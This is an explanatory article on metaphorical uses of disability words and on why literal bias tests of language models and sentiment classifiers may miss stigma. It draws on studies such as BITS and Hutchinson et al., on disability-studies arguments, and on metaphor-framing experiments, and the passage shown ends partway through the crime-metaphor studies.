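# Metaphorical uses of disability terms in language models and what literal bias tests miss

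## Literal and metaphorical uses of disability words

English speakers use "blind" in several senses. "The bank hired a blind accountant" describes a person who cannot see. "The board was blind to the risk" describes people who failed to notice something, though they may see perfectly well. "The journal sent the paper out for blind review" describes a procedure in which the reviewers do not know who wrote the paper, which is meant to make the review fairer.

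A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text that contains all three. Researchers who test such models for bias against disabled people usually use only sentences like the one about the accountant and leave out metaphors like the one about the board. Their tests may therefore miss stigma, meaning the marking of a group as lesser, with the stereotypes, distance and exclusion that follow, though the metaphors may also be harmless. Including metaphors could make the scores of different groups less comparable. "Blind" is often used as a metaphor and "wheelchair user" is not, so the two groups' scores might no longer measure the same thing on the same scale, and the difference between them would then mean little.

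Robertson, Magee and Soldatić (2022), in *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm*, raised the question of whether to count metaphorical uses of disability words after testing two language models for bias involving disability, religion and gender. They saw good reason to count the metaphors, as part of how society marginalises disabled people, but noted that this would make results hard to compare with those of other tests.

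A disability term is a word or phrase whose literal sense names a disability, an impairment or a person who has one. A literal use refers to an actual disability or disabled person, and a metaphorical use applies the term to something else. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) defines ableism as discrimination and social prejudice against disabled people, grounded in the belief that non-disabled ways of being are superior. Drawing on style guides, the paper adds that stigma often works through framing and metaphor as well as through openly harmful words.

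### Kinds of non-literal use

*Metaphorical Polysemy Detection* (Maudslay and Teufel, 2022) describes a three-step procedure that linguists use to decide whether a word in a sentence is a metaphor. The first step is to work out what the word means in the sentence. The second is to check whether it has a more basic meaning elsewhere, where "basic" means more concrete, closer to the body, less vague or historically older. If it does, the third step is to ask whether a reader can understand the meaning in the sentence by comparison with the basic one. "Blind to the risk" is clearly a metaphor by this test, because "blind" means unaware here and unable to see elsewhere, and readers can understand not noticing as a kind of not seeing.

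Maudslay and Teufel also separate novel metaphors, which a speaker invents for the occasion, from conventional metaphors, which a whole language community has adopted and dictionaries list as word senses. The difference is one of degree, and most familiar metaphors that use disability terms are highly conventional, such as a complaint that "fell on deaf ears", a "tone-deaf" speech, or debt that "crippled" the economy. Merriam-Webster's entry for *blind* gives "unable or unwilling to discern or judge" directly after the literal sense, with a parent blind to a child's faults as the example. *Applying the Principles of Universal Design to Make Astronomy More Accessible* (Quirk and Rice, 2025) lists "deaf ears", "tone deaf" and "blindspot" among phrases for astronomers to avoid, because people use them to mean ignorance or not listening. The same list includes "wheelchair bound" and "suffering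 from", which are badly chosen but literal, since they describe disabled people. Anyone who turns such a list into a test has to separate the metaphorical phrases from the literal ones.

The literal sense of some words has faded so far that many speakers rarely encounter it. Merriam-Webster's entry for *lame* still includes both a horse that had gone lame and a lame apology, but few people who complain about the apology are thinking of a limp. The literal sense of *dumb* has faded further. Merriam-Webster now lists "lacking intelligence" first and labels "lacking the ability to speak" dated and offensive. Lack of speech is the word's oldest recorded meaning, from before the 12th century, and schools still had the word in their names in the early 19th century.

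Psychologists once used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" as grades of intellectual disability. A 1912 book quoted in Merriam-Webster's *The Clinical History of 'Moron,' 'Idiot,' and 'Imbecile'* set the upper limit for an "idiot" at the mental development of a child of about two, for an "imbecile" at about seven and for a "moron" at about twelve. Only "moron" began as a diagnosis. "Idiot" has been in English since the 14th century, and playwrights were using it as an insult by the 17th. Psychologists adopted it later, so the modern insult does not come simply from the clinical term. People disagree about whether these words can still add to stigma now that their clinical meaning has faded.

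Current psychiatric diagnoses are also used as metaphors, even though their literal senses are still in common use. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary's entry *schizophrenic* includes an informal sense for people who keep changing their minds or hold opposed opinions, with an example about American attitudes to guns. "A schizophrenic policy" uses the same metaphor. Dictionary.com's entry *schizophrenic* includes the example "a totally schizophrenic plot", but recommends "contradictory" or "inconsistent" instead.

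*Use of Schizophrenia as a Metaphor in U.S. Newspapers* examined a random sample of 1,740 articles from 1996 or 1997 and found metaphor in 28 percent of those mentioning schizophrenia and 1 percent of those mentioning cancer. Castano (2023), in *What is in a word?*, later looked beyond the news, studying schizophrenia terms in a large corpus of contemporary American English. For *Psychiatry on Twitter*, annotators marked 633 of 1,300 French-language tweets with schizophrenia and psychosis terms as misuse with a negative tone. They found misuse in 70 percent of the tweets with the shortened form "schizo" and 25 percent of those with the full word "schizophrène", though they had only 73 of the latter. The French and American figures are not directly comparable because "misuse" and "metaphor" are different labels, but both suggest that figurative use of this diagnosis is not rare.

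Engineers, programmers and statisticians also use disability words as technical terms, such as "disabled account", "sanity check" and "dummy value". A "dumb terminal" cannot process data, a "dumb barge" cannot propel itself, and a "blind wall" has no opening. These terms are mostly neutral descriptions that blame nobody. They matter because language models learn from a large amount of technical writing. Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues (2021), in *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models*, point out that "disabled" in technical literature has often meant only "switched off".

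Some metaphorical uses are neutral or even favourable. "Justice is blind" is praise, because it means that a good judge ignores who is in the dock. Blind review and blind taste tests likewise protect judgement from bias by withholding certain facts. Merriam-Webster nonetheless labels the blind-test sense "sometimes offensive", as it does "blind loyalty", but leaves "blind chance" and "blind wall" unlabelled. According to its usage note, the more negative a figurative use of "blind" is, the more likely it is to offend. By that rule, "blind review" should be much less likely to offend than "a blind board".

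"Disabled", said of a device, may not be a metaphor. Merriam-Webster's entry *disabled* lists "rendered inoperative" as a separate sense, with a disabled alarm as the example. Its entry *disable* traces the verb to a Middle English word, built on "able", for depriving someone of legal rights. On that history, a disabled account is one that someone has made unable to do something, with no comparison to a human body, though some readers may still hear one. The three-step procedure does not settle the matter, because "basic" can mean closer to the body, which favours the impairment sense, or historically older, which favours the legal one.

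The other hard case is the insult aimed at a person. "You idiot" disparages the person's intelligence, roughly as the clinical grade did. Merriam-Webster describes the target as someone who acts stupidly but is not necessarily cognitively impaired. Since the target sometimes is impaired, the insult is partly literal. One of Merriam-Webster's examples for "blind", that you would have to be really blind to think something was a good idea, also refers to a person, but it concerns judgement, not eyesight. Checking whether a sentence mentions a person is therefore not enough to tell a literal use from a metaphorical one.

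### Models, classifiers and swapped words

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a stretch of text. During training, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every word or fragment of a word), then adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the numbers reflect in great detail which words appear near which others. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) quotes the linguist J. R. Firth on the underlying idea: "you shall know a word by the company it keeps".

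This works without anyone sorting the text into literal and metaphorical uses, which are thoroughly mixed in ordinary text. Merriam-Webster automatically gathers recent examples of "disabled" from the web. Its examples from a few days in June 2026 include a disabled veteran and a company that disabled two AI models for its customers.

Older systems stored one list of numbers for each word, whatever its sense. Current models use the transformer, an architecture that computes a representation of a word from the words around it, so "blind" can be represented differently in "blind accountant" and "blind to the risk". Magee and colleagues, who worked with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, note that transformers can distinguish the meanings of a word like "like", but that their performance on metaphorical modifiers varies. Those models are far smaller than the ones in use now, so this observation may be out of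 date.

A sentiment classifier takes a text and returns a sentiment score, a number for how negative or positive the text reads. Firms use such classifiers, for instance, to track what people write about their brands. Some, like VADER, apply rules to a list of rated words; others learn from sentences that people have labelled. Google's classifier runs from −1 to +1, while Magee and colleagues used scores between 0 and 1, so a 0.4 means different things on the two scales. A toxicity classifier works in much the same way but scores how likely a text is to be abusive. In Hutchinson and colleagues' examples, the toxicity classifier Perspective API scored "I am a tall person" at 0.03 and "I am a blind person" at 0.39.

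Perturbation means replacing one term in a sentence and measuring how the score changes. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) developed the technique with the names of well-known people in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*. One toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69, though both express the same hatred. Hutchinson and colleagues applied the technique to disability by replacing "he" or "she" in real sentences from Reddit with phrases such as "a deaf person". The same comparison can be made with a template, which is a fixed sentence with a slot for the term. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) wrote ten templates for *Automated Ableism*, including "I have a ___ friend" and "They are parents of a ___ child".

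Here is a small case from Venkit and colleagues. TextBlob, a free sentiment tool, scores "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0.00 and "My neighbour is a blind person" at −0.50. Nothing bad has happened to the neighbour in either sentence; the half-point drop comes from swapping one adjective. A single pair proves little, so a test takes many sentences and averages. Write *f* for the classifier's score:

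sentiment gap = average of [*f*(sentence with the group term) − *f*(same sentence without it)]

Over their full set of templates, Venkit and colleagues found a TextBlob gap of −0.21 for five everyday terms, including "deaf", "blind" and "autistic", and a gap of 0.00 for five clinical terms, such as "hearing loss" and "visual impairment". With VADER the pattern reversed, and the gap was −0.05 for the everyday terms and −0.25 for the clinical ones. The two lists name overlapping groups of people, so a gap depends on the wording and the classifier as well as on who the sentence is about.

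Tests of this kind are literal bias tests, which compare scores or outputs for sentences about people that differ only in the group named. Researchers still use paired comparisons with recent models. *AccessEval* (2025) scored large language models' answers to neutral and disability-related questions. Answers about hearing impairments were over 67 percent more negative in sentiment than answers to the neutral questions, the widest difference among nine disability categories.

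Perturbation assumes that a sentence's score should not change when the name in it changes. Prabhakaran and colleagues state this assumption openly and note that "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different scores, because the meaning of the sentence depends on the name. The assumption seems to hold when a sentence describes a neighbour as blind instead of tall, but it fails when a sentence describes a board as blind to a risk, because that sentence is a criticism and should get a low score.

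## How negative sentiment becomes attached to the words

"The board was blind to the risk" is a criticism and deserves a low sentiment score. It is a problem if the word "blind" also lowers the score of "the bank hired a blind accountant", which criticises nobody. This could happen through leakage, where a program learns a negative value for "blind" from the metaphors and then applies it to sentences about people who cannot see. It could also happen if writers mostly mention disabled people in connection with bad things, because the literal uses would then lower the score even without the metaphors.

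### From training text to score

The simplest sentiment programs use lists of words with sentiment ratings. People rate the words in some lists by hand, while for others a program estimates each word's rating from texts in which it appears. Mohammad (2020) reports in the survey *Sentiment Analysis* that hand-made lists tend to have a few thousand entries, while automatic ones can have hundreds of thousands.

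Suppose such a program builds its list from business news, where "blind" appears mostly in complaints about managers who missed something. The word gets a negative value, and if the list holds only one value for each spelling, the same value applies to the blind accountant. Mohammad's example of the problem is "hug", which is affectionate when Mary hugs her daughter and unemotional when a pipeline hugs a state border. A single entry for "hug" could make the program rate the pipeline sentence as affectionate. That error would apply the literal sense's value to the metaphor, while the worry with "blind" is that the metaphor's value will be applied to the literal sense.

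Some sentiment lists give each sense of a word its own value. Bond and Choo built one for English in *Sense and Sentiment* (2022), partly on the basis that synonyms tend to have similar sentiment and antonyms opposite sentiment. To use such a list properly, a program must first identify which sense a sentence uses, which Mohammad still counted among the field's challenges in 2020. The antonym rule could also make "blind" negative even in its literal sense, if "sighted" is positive.

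Older language systems store a list of numbers for each word, called a word embedding. Every use of "blind" in the training text adjusts the same list, whether the sentence is about a blind accountant or a board that is blind to a risk, so the embedding blends all the word's senses, weighted by how common each one is.

Some invented numbers give a feel for the size of the effect. Say that 40 percent of the uses of "blind" are metaphorical and occur in text with an average sentiment of −0.6, and that the other 60 percent are literal, with an average of −0.05. If the word simply takes on the average of its surroundings, its value is

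0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × (−0.05) = −0.24 − 0.03 = −0.27

The literal uses alone would have given a score of −0.05. Metaphorical uses, in sentences about boards, governments and fools, therefore lower the starting score of a sentence about a blind person by 0.22. A term with almost no metaphorical uses, such as "wheelchair user", would stay at about −0.05. Two groups could then get quite different scores even if people wrote about them in exactly the same tone.

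The size of the leak depends on how common the metaphors are and how much more negative they are than the literal uses. If only 10 percent of the uses were metaphorical, the leak in this example would shrink from 0.22 to about 0.06. Real embeddings do not store a sentiment value, so a classifier has to derive one from the blended numbers, and its estimate may be inaccurate.

Transformers also begin with one stored list of numbers for each word or word fragment, but they revise it, layer by layer, to fit the sentence. Programs that detect metaphors rely on this. Aono, Sasano and Takeda (2024), in *Verifying Claims About Metaphors with Large-Scale Automatic Metaphor Identification*, used one that compares a word's numbers in a given sentence with its numbers in a basic, literal use. A large difference suggests a metaphor. The program classed "attack" as metaphorical in 99 percent of the sentences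 about attacking an idea and 18 percent of those about attacking a ship. The second figure seems high, since navies literally attack ships. Some of those sentences may be metaphors, but the program probably misclassified others.

Even if a transformer separates the senses of a word perfectly, a sentiment classifier that uses it can still treat the word as negative in every sense. The classifier usually gets a last round of training on sentences that people have labelled positive or negative. If those sentences are film reviews, nearly every "lame" in them will be a complaint about a joke or a plot, so the training wouldn't correct a classifier that also treated the word as negative in a sentence about somebody's leg.

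### Whether metaphors are more emotional

The worked example relied on the assumption that metaphorical uses are much more negative than literal ones. Research on metaphor in general supports the weaker claim that metaphors tend to convey more emotion.

In *Metaphor as a Medium for Emotion*, Mohammad, Shutova and Turney (2016) tested whether English verbs convey more emotion when used metaphorically. They took example sentences from WordNet, a database that arranges words by sense, and asked at least ten people per sentence whether the verb was literal or metaphorical. They kept the sentences on which at least 70 percent agreed. For 171 of the metaphors, they then wrote a literal version by changing only the verb, so that "Life in the camp drained him" became "Life in the camp weakened him". Judges found the metaphor more emotional in 83.6 percent of these pairs and the literal version more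 emotional in 9.9 percent. When the judges saw the sentences one at a time, they found some emotion in 136 of the 171 metaphors and in 55 of the literal versions.

Another comparison paired metaphorical and literal sentences that shared a verb but no other content, such as "Life in the camp drained him" and "We drained the oil tank". Judges rated the metaphor as more emotional in 59.4 percent of 355 such pairs, and the literal sentence in 8.7 percent. This is closer to the leakage question because it compares two uses of one word, but the result may not carry over to disability terms. Draining an oil tank is a dull event, so almost any metaphor will be more emotional. Many readers would find "The accident crippled him" more upsetting than "debt crippled the economy". Mohammad and colleagues also tested only verbs, which leaves out the adjectives "blind" and "deaf", and their judges rated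 how much emotion a sentence conveyed but not whether that emotion was good or bad.

Strong emotion can be positive. Dorji and Durgin (2025), in *Figurative Language Is (Implicitly) More Dynamic And Emotionally Deeper Than Literal Language*, found that emotional depth was a separate dimension of people's ratings from evaluation. Aono and colleagues studied metaphor and emotion in 120,000 sentences from the web, which a sentiment classifier had sorted into positive, negative and neutral. Of the emotional sentences, 88.5 percent contained at least one metaphor, against 86.2 percent of the neutral ones. The difference is statistically solid in a sample this large, but it is small. Metaphor was also more common in positive sentences (89.5 percent) than in negative ones (87.4 percent), so these figures give little reason to treat it as a sign of negativity.

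The best evidence that metaphors tend to appear in more negative text comes from Piccirilli, Fraser and Schulte im Walde (2026), in *Floating or Suggesting Ideas*. They collected about two million sentences containing a phrase from one of 297 pairs of near-synonyms, such as the metaphorical "float an idea" and the literal "suggest an idea". They masked the verb and its object so that they measured only the surrounding text, which is also what an embedding learns from. The text around the metaphors had more words to do with fear, disgust and pain, while the text around the literal phrases was more positive. These differences were statistically significant but all small. When the researchers looked at each pair separately across all their measures, which covered grammar and vocabulary as well as emotion, 80 of the 93 pairs with clear differences between the two versions showed no consistent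 direction.

So metaphor alone does not explain the −0.6 in the worked example. If "blind" gets a strongly negative value from its metaphors, it must be because of what those particular metaphors mean, usually that someone has failed to notice or understand something. This explanation is plausible for "blind to the risk" but less so for "blind review". None of these studies measured this effect for disability terms.

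### The BITS results

Venkit and colleagues came closer to the question with BITS (Bias Identification Test in Sentiment), a collection of test sentences that includes their ten templates. Five templates are neutral, such as "My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden". The other five contain a word for an emotion or an event, such as "wonderful" or "heartbreaking" in the second slot of "The dinner with my ___ sibling was ___". The first slot takes one of twenty terms: five everyday disability terms, five clinical ones, five terms for non-disabled people, such as "neurotypical", and five common adjectives, such as "big" and "new". BITS has 1,920 sentences in total, including 420 control sentences that mention no group.

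They ran the sentences through four sentiment tools and two versions of Toxic-BERT, a toxicity classifier. The table gives the average change in score that each group of terms caused. For the sentiment tools, a negative number means the sentence became more negative, and for Toxic-BERT, a positive number means it became more toxic.

| Tool | Everyday disability terms | Clinical disability terms | Terms for non-disabled people | Common adjectives |
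|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| VADER | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Google | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| DistilBERT | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Toxic-BERT, original version | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Toxic-BERT, "unbiased" version | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

TextBlob's row shows the pattern we would expect if negative sentiment carried over from metaphorical uses of the words. "Blind" and "deaf" have familiar metaphorical uses, while "visual impairment" does not. Both versions of Toxic-BERT show the same pattern, but insults are another obvious possible cause there, since people use "autistic" and "mentally handicapped" as insults far more often than "Autism Spectrum Disorder".

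VADER's row shows the reverse, which leakage from metaphor does not explain. The wording of the clinical terms is a more likely cause. Venkit and colleagues used "Autism Spectrum Disorder", "Attention Deficit Disorder", "Depression", "Hearing Loss" and "Visual Impairment", all of which contain a word that is negative in ordinary English. If "disorder" and "loss" have low ratings on VADER's word list, any sentence containing them will score badly. This is an inference, because the published results do not give a gap for each term.

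DistilBERT, a transformer, lowered scores by about 0.14 for both kinds of disability term, compared with 0.05 or 0.06 for the two comparison groups. If metaphors were the main cause, the drop should have been clearly larger for the everyday terms. The similar drops suggest that DistilBERT had associated disability itself with negative text, whatever the wording. Scores from Google's tool fell no further for disability terms than for common adjectives such as "good" and "big". That makes them harder to interpret as evidence of bias, although Venkit and colleagues conclude that all six tools are biased against disabled people.

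In a separate part of the study, Venkit and colleagues took posts about disability from Reddit and Twitter and replaced "disability" or "disabled" with the same twenty terms, which gave 4,201 sentences. DistilBERT again gave similar average scores to the two kinds of disability term, −0.44 for clinical terms and −0.41 for everyday ones. When the researchers removed the group terms from the posts, the scores were neutral. They concluded that the conversations were not the main source of the negative scores and that the tools had learned to associate the terms with negativity during training. The test makes it unlikely that the posts were simply gloomy, but it cannot show which sentences in the training text produced the association or whether those sentences were metaphorical.

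### What TextBlob's word list contains

TextBlob's scores are easier to trace because it takes its values from a public word list by De Smedt and Daelemans. The list has a separate entry for each sense of a word, with a value on TextBlob's documented scale of −1 to 1. "Blind" has three entries, each with the value −0.5. One is the literal sense, "unable to see". The other two are "unable or unwilling to perceive or understand" and "not based on reason or evidence", which Open English Wordnet (2024) illustrates with "blind to the consequences" and "blind faith".

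TextBlob appears to score a word by averaging its entries. "Beautiful" has two, at 0.7 and 1.0, and their average, 0.85, is the score that Venkit and colleagues report for "My neighbour is a beautiful person". Averaging can make the sentiment of one sense affect the score of another. The list scores "alcoholic" at −0.5 when it means addicted to alcohol and 0 when it means containing alcohol, so an alcoholic drink would get −0.25 by this method.

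For "blind", though, the averaging in the worked example does not affect the score. The blind neighbour would still score −0.50 without the two metaphorical entries, because the score comes from the value for the literal sense.

The literal sense may have that value because whoever set it mostly knew "blind" as a word of criticism, in which case metaphor had already influenced the value. Or the value may reflect the belief that being unable to see is bad. The list offers some support for the second explanation, since it also gives +0.5 to "able" in the sense "having a strong healthy body". Treating a strong, healthy body as good and an inability to see as bad involves no metaphor and is close to a definition of ableism.

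Someone might also choose −0.5 because they think of blindness as a misfortune, without feeling any contempt for blind people. Mohammad points out in the survey that a sentence can describe a bad event without expressing a bad attitude, as when a speaker mentions the refugee crisis that the war in Syria created. A program that uses the list has only one number in either case, so a user cannot tell from the score whether it reflects contempt or a belief that blindness is a misfortune.

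"Blind" does not account for TextBlob's whole gap either. If it lowered the score of every sentence it appeared in by 0.5 and the other four everyday terms had no effect, the average would be −0.10, about half of the actual −0.21. Other terms must account for some of the rest, though "mentally handicapped" apparently contributes little. It lowered the neighbour sentence's score only to −0.10, a fifth of the penalty for "blind", even though "blind" is the ordinary, accepted word. The clinical terms may score 0.00 because they are nouns and De Smedt and Daelemans mainly listed adjectives. Nouns missing from the list would add nothing to a sentence's score, so the zero would not reflect attitudes toward people with visual impairments.

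### Negative topics in literal text

The main alternative to the leakage explanation is that people often write about disability alongside things that are bad in themselves. Hutchinson and colleagues gathered evidence for this in 2020, after measuring the bias with 56 phrases for disabled people. They had used the advice of three American organisations to sort the phrases into recommended ones, such as "a blind person" and "a person with depression", and ones that were not recommended, such as "a sight-deficient person" and "an insane person".

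Across 1,000 Reddit sentences, the recommended phrases raised the toxicity score by an average of 0.007 compared with "he" or "she", and the discouraged phrases raised it by 0.057, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both increases are far smaller than those in the study's best-known examples. "I am a blind person" scored 0.31 higher than "I am a person", but that sentence has few other words to affect the score. Other words presumably had more influence in the Reddit sentences. Some of the larger rise for the discouraged phrases may come from insults, because people often use "insane" to mean foolish or extreme. The averages do not separate phrases used this way from those that are not, such as "sight-deficient".

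They also tested BERT, an early transformer, by having it complete sentences such as "A deaf person is ___". To keep the disability phrase from affecting the sentiment score, they put each of BERT's ten most likely words into "A person is ___" and scored that sentence with Google's sentiment tool. For most of the disability phrases, a larger share of the words scored negative than for phrases that mentioned no disability. BERT therefore had the negative association before anyone trained it to judge sentiment.

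Hutchinson and colleagues looked for the source of the association in a collection of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. About 405,000 of the comments were also labelled for mentions of disability. Of the 4,889 that mentioned psychiatric or mental illness, 21 percent were toxic, compared with 8 percent of the whole collection. A classifier trained on such data will do better at its task if it treats a mention of mental illness as a sign of toxicity, even when the comment is harmless.

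They then looked for words that were unusually common in these comments, using equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic ones so that toxicity alone would not determine the result. Scores above 1.96 are statistically significant. "Treatment" scored 9.6 and "therapy" 4.2, as one might expect, but "homeless" scored 12.2, "guns" 8.4 and "drugs" 6.2. A model that learns what a word means from the words around it will place mental illness near homelessness, gun violence and addiction, even if the sentences it learns from are all literal.

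This evidence covers only mental illness, because each of the other disability categories had fewer than 100 comments. The study has no comparable evidence about topics for "blind", "deaf" and "lame", which have some of the most familiar metaphors. It also did not separate literal from figurative mentions, so it may well have grouped a comment calling a politician mentally ill in an argument about guns with one about beds in a homeless shelter.

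Neither Hutchinson and colleagues nor Venkit and colleagues separates the two sources, and a score alone cannot distinguish them. In the worked example, "blind" scored −0.27 because 40 percent of its uses were hostile metaphors. It would score the same with no metaphorical uses if the literal text about blind people averaged −0.27. Researchers could tell these cases apart by scoring each sense separately, or by comparing two literal terms for the same people, only one of which has common metaphors. If leakage is the cause, the term with the metaphors should score worse, while negative topics should affect both. "Blind" and "visual impairment" nearly make such a pair, but "impairment" itself sounds negative, which spoils the comparison.

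Both studies tested technology that is now outdated (word lists, small classifiers and BERT, in 2020 and 2023), so their figures should not be taken as measurements of current chatbots. AccessEval found in 2025 that large language models gave more negative answers about hearing impairments, but this result has the same ambiguity. The negativity could come from the common use of "deaf" as a metaphor for refusing to listen, or from the questions, since a question about hearing loss invites an answer about difficulties.

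Each source may matter more or less in newer models. A model that uses context better should confuse the blind accountant with the blind board less often, so leakage from metaphor should shrink as models improve. Better use of context would help much less with literal text that repeatedly mentions mental illness and guns together, because the model already interprets those words correctly.

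## Whether metaphors add to stigma

A sentiment program may learn a negative score for "blind" from complaints that call careless boards blind, and then apply that score to blind people. Well before anyone tested language models for this, scholars in disability studies, which examines disability as a social and cultural matter as well as a medical one, were arguing that human readers do something similar. If they are right, bias tests that leave out metaphors miss a source of stigma.

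### The argument and its premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A metaphor such as "a lame excuse" conveys a fault only if the reader takes the impairment to be a lack.
2. Hearing such metaphors again and again makes that assumption seem natural.
3. People who find the assumption natural apply it to actual disabled people.
4. So the metaphors add to stigma, even in sentences that mention no disabled person.

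*Metaphorically Speaking* (Schalk, 2013) defends the first premise with a close reading of *The Will to Change*, a 2004 book about men and love by the feminist writer bell hooks. In it, hooks writes that patriarchy "demands of men that they become and remain emotional cripples". Schalk borrows two terms from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory of metaphor. The source domain is the concrete thing a metaphor draws on, here disability. The target domain is the abstract thing it describes, here the harm that patriarchy does to men's emotional lives.

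Schalk notices that hooks uses "crippled", "wounded", "mutilated" and "unhealthy" interchangeably. A wound may heal and usually comes from someone else, while mutilation is permanent and self-mutilation is a person's own doing. The book therefore leaves it unclear who is damaging the men and whether they can recover. All four words are negative. The remedy hooks offers is healing, through feminism and the men's own will, and Schalk counts thirteen uses of "heal" and another thirteen references to health.

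Schalk then tries to read the phrase without assuming that disability is bad. If a mobility impairment is just a different way of moving, the problem lies with buildings that have no ramps, and "emotional cripples" are men who show love in ways that other people fail to recognise. On that reading, everyone else should adapt to these men, and there is no particular need to end patriarchy. This is the opposite of what hooks means. Her metaphor supports her argument only if the reader takes disability to be simply bad, which is what the first premise claims.

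Schalk's reading of this phrase is convincing, but she chose a new metaphor that bell hooks sustains through a whole book, and she sets conventional metaphors aside. Ben-Moshe's *Lame Idea* (2005), an essay for university teachers, covers everyday ones such as "dumb luck", "felt paralyzed" and an argument that "fell on deaf ears". In most of them the disability word stands for a deficiency. Ben-Moshe objects that the deficiency is imaginary, since blind people get knowledge in other ways and paralysed people can move about with wheelchairs and assistants. May and Ferri (2005), whose work Schalk builds on, found the same pattern in feminist theory, where writers often treat disability as the opposite of knowledge or as a way of being stuck. In the introduction to an anthology of disabled poets, which Jacket2 quotes, Kathi Wolfe complains of poems that use blindness to mean spiritual ignorance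 or moral failure.

This argument has a gap, though. To understand "blind to the risk", a reader needs to know that blind people cannot see and that seeing often stands for knowing, but does not have to believe that blind people are ignorant. The inability to see is part of the definition of blindness, whereas stigma involves assuming a much broader inability, such as being unable to manage a job. "Emotional cripples" does seem to rely on a broader assumption, but many conventional metaphors may not.

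Vidali (2010), whom Schalk quotes at length, offers a partial reply. Lakoff and Johnson held that people build metaphors such as "knowing is seeing" from bodily experience that everyone shares. Vidali points out that not everyone sees, so the theory takes non-disabled bodies as the standard. Schalk adds that most people who use blindness as a metaphor have never been blind, so they draw on what they imagine blindness is like.

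Sighted people can badly misjudge what blindness is like. In the two experiments of *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, participants who went through a difficult simulation of blindness afterwards judged blind people less capable of work and independent living than other participants did, including those who had only watched someone else do the simulation. They had experienced something like the first hours of blindness, but none of the adaptation that follows. A simulation is a far stronger experience than a figure of speech, but the result suggests that people easily conclude that blind people cannot cope.

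The second and third premises are claims about cause and effect, which close reading cannot establish. Stigma could also produce the metaphors. Schalk herself writes that words such as "crippled" and "idiot" have kept their insulting tone because of wider negative ideas about disability, which makes the metaphors partly a result of those ideas. The Hastings Center's *Disability as Metaphor* describes the work of Liz Bowen, who argues that phrases like "crippling poverty" reinforce damaging associations. It cites a study in which 82.4 percent of physicians said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. That belief is common, but the figure can't establish whether the phrases caused it or only reflect it.

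Dorfman (2022), in *Disability as Metaphor in American Law*, makes a separate argument that applies even when the metaphors are not negative. Courts use "disability" for any legal incapacity, such as an inability to file a claim, and some advocates describe poverty or racial inequality as disabling in order to argue for similar remedies. Dorfman thinks this stretches the word so far that disabled people's experiences come to seem trivial and commonplace. If so, even a sympathetic metaphor could harm disabled people, more by reducing attention and legal support than by worsening anyone's opinion of them.

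### Four routes to harm

If metaphors do add to stigma, a sentence that calls a careless board "blind" could affect a blind person in at least four ways, and researchers would need different evidence for each.

The simplest way metaphors could add to stigma is through learned association. People who keep meeting "blind" in descriptions of failure may start to feel slightly worse about blind people without noticing. This is the human version of leakage in a word embedding. To test it, researchers could have one group read criticism that uses the metaphors and another read the same criticism in plain words, then measure both groups' attitudes toward blind people in a task that seems unrelated. The plain version is a control, since criticism of any kind might make readers feel worse about everybody. One sitting would still be a weak test, because the argument is about years of repetition.

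Metaphors could add to stigma through framing, which affects reasoning more than feeling. Someone used to thinking of ignorance as blindness might begin to treat blindness as a kind of ignorance, and so offer a blind colleague supervision when the colleague needs an accessible file. Evidence for this route would have to show that metaphors change people's judgements or decisions about disabled people.

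A metaphor can also suggest to disabled readers that the writer did not have them in mind. This can do harm without changing anyone else's attitude. Ben-Moshe, who uses a wheelchair, describes a student who said "I was paralyzed" to mean not knowing what to do. Ben-Moshe thought, "funny, I'm paralyzed, but I do know what to do", and stopped listening to the student's complaint. This is direct evidence of the effect in one person. To test this more widely, researchers would need to ask many disabled readers, and ideally compare their responses to the same text with and without the metaphor.

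The last route is licence, where people who already look down on a group may express that view more openly when they hear others treat the group with contempt. Evidence for this would be a change in what prejudiced people say or do, even if their private opinions stayed the same.

No published experiment seems to have exposed people to disability metaphors and then measured their attitudes to disabled people. NASET's *Stigmatizing Disability Using Ableist Language*, a review for teachers, aimed to cover the effects of disability metaphors in schools, but many of the articles it includes do not directly address them. The case for the first two routes and the last therefore rests on experiments on other subjects.

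### Beasts, viruses and crime

Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran the best-known experiments on whether metaphors affect reasoning. In the first, 485 people read a short report about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. The report called crime either "a wild beast preying on" the city or "a virus infecting" it, and a later phrase echoed the metaphor. The researchers then asked what Addison should do. Enforcement, such as catching and punishing criminals, was the more popular answer overall, but readers of the beast version were more likely to suggest it than readers of the virus version, who were more likely to suggest social reform.

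In later experiments, a single word, "beast" or "virus", was enough to produce the difference. The difference disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the text, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how people understand what comes after it. Few participants could remember which word they had read.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, doubted that one word alone accounted for the effect. In the rest of the text, Addison's "defense systems have weakened" and it had "succumbed to" crime, phrases that suit an attack by either a beast or a virus. They wrote versions without these phrases, and others that called crime a "problem", to test whether either metaphor moved people away from a neutral starting point. They ran one experiment in Dutch and three in English, and in the first two they also asked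 people for their policy preferences before showing them the text.

The choice of metaphor made no difference in any of the four experiments. Reading about crime made people more in favor of enforcement whichever version they saw. Each of the first three experiments had about a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small one. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and they made the fourth experiment at least that large.

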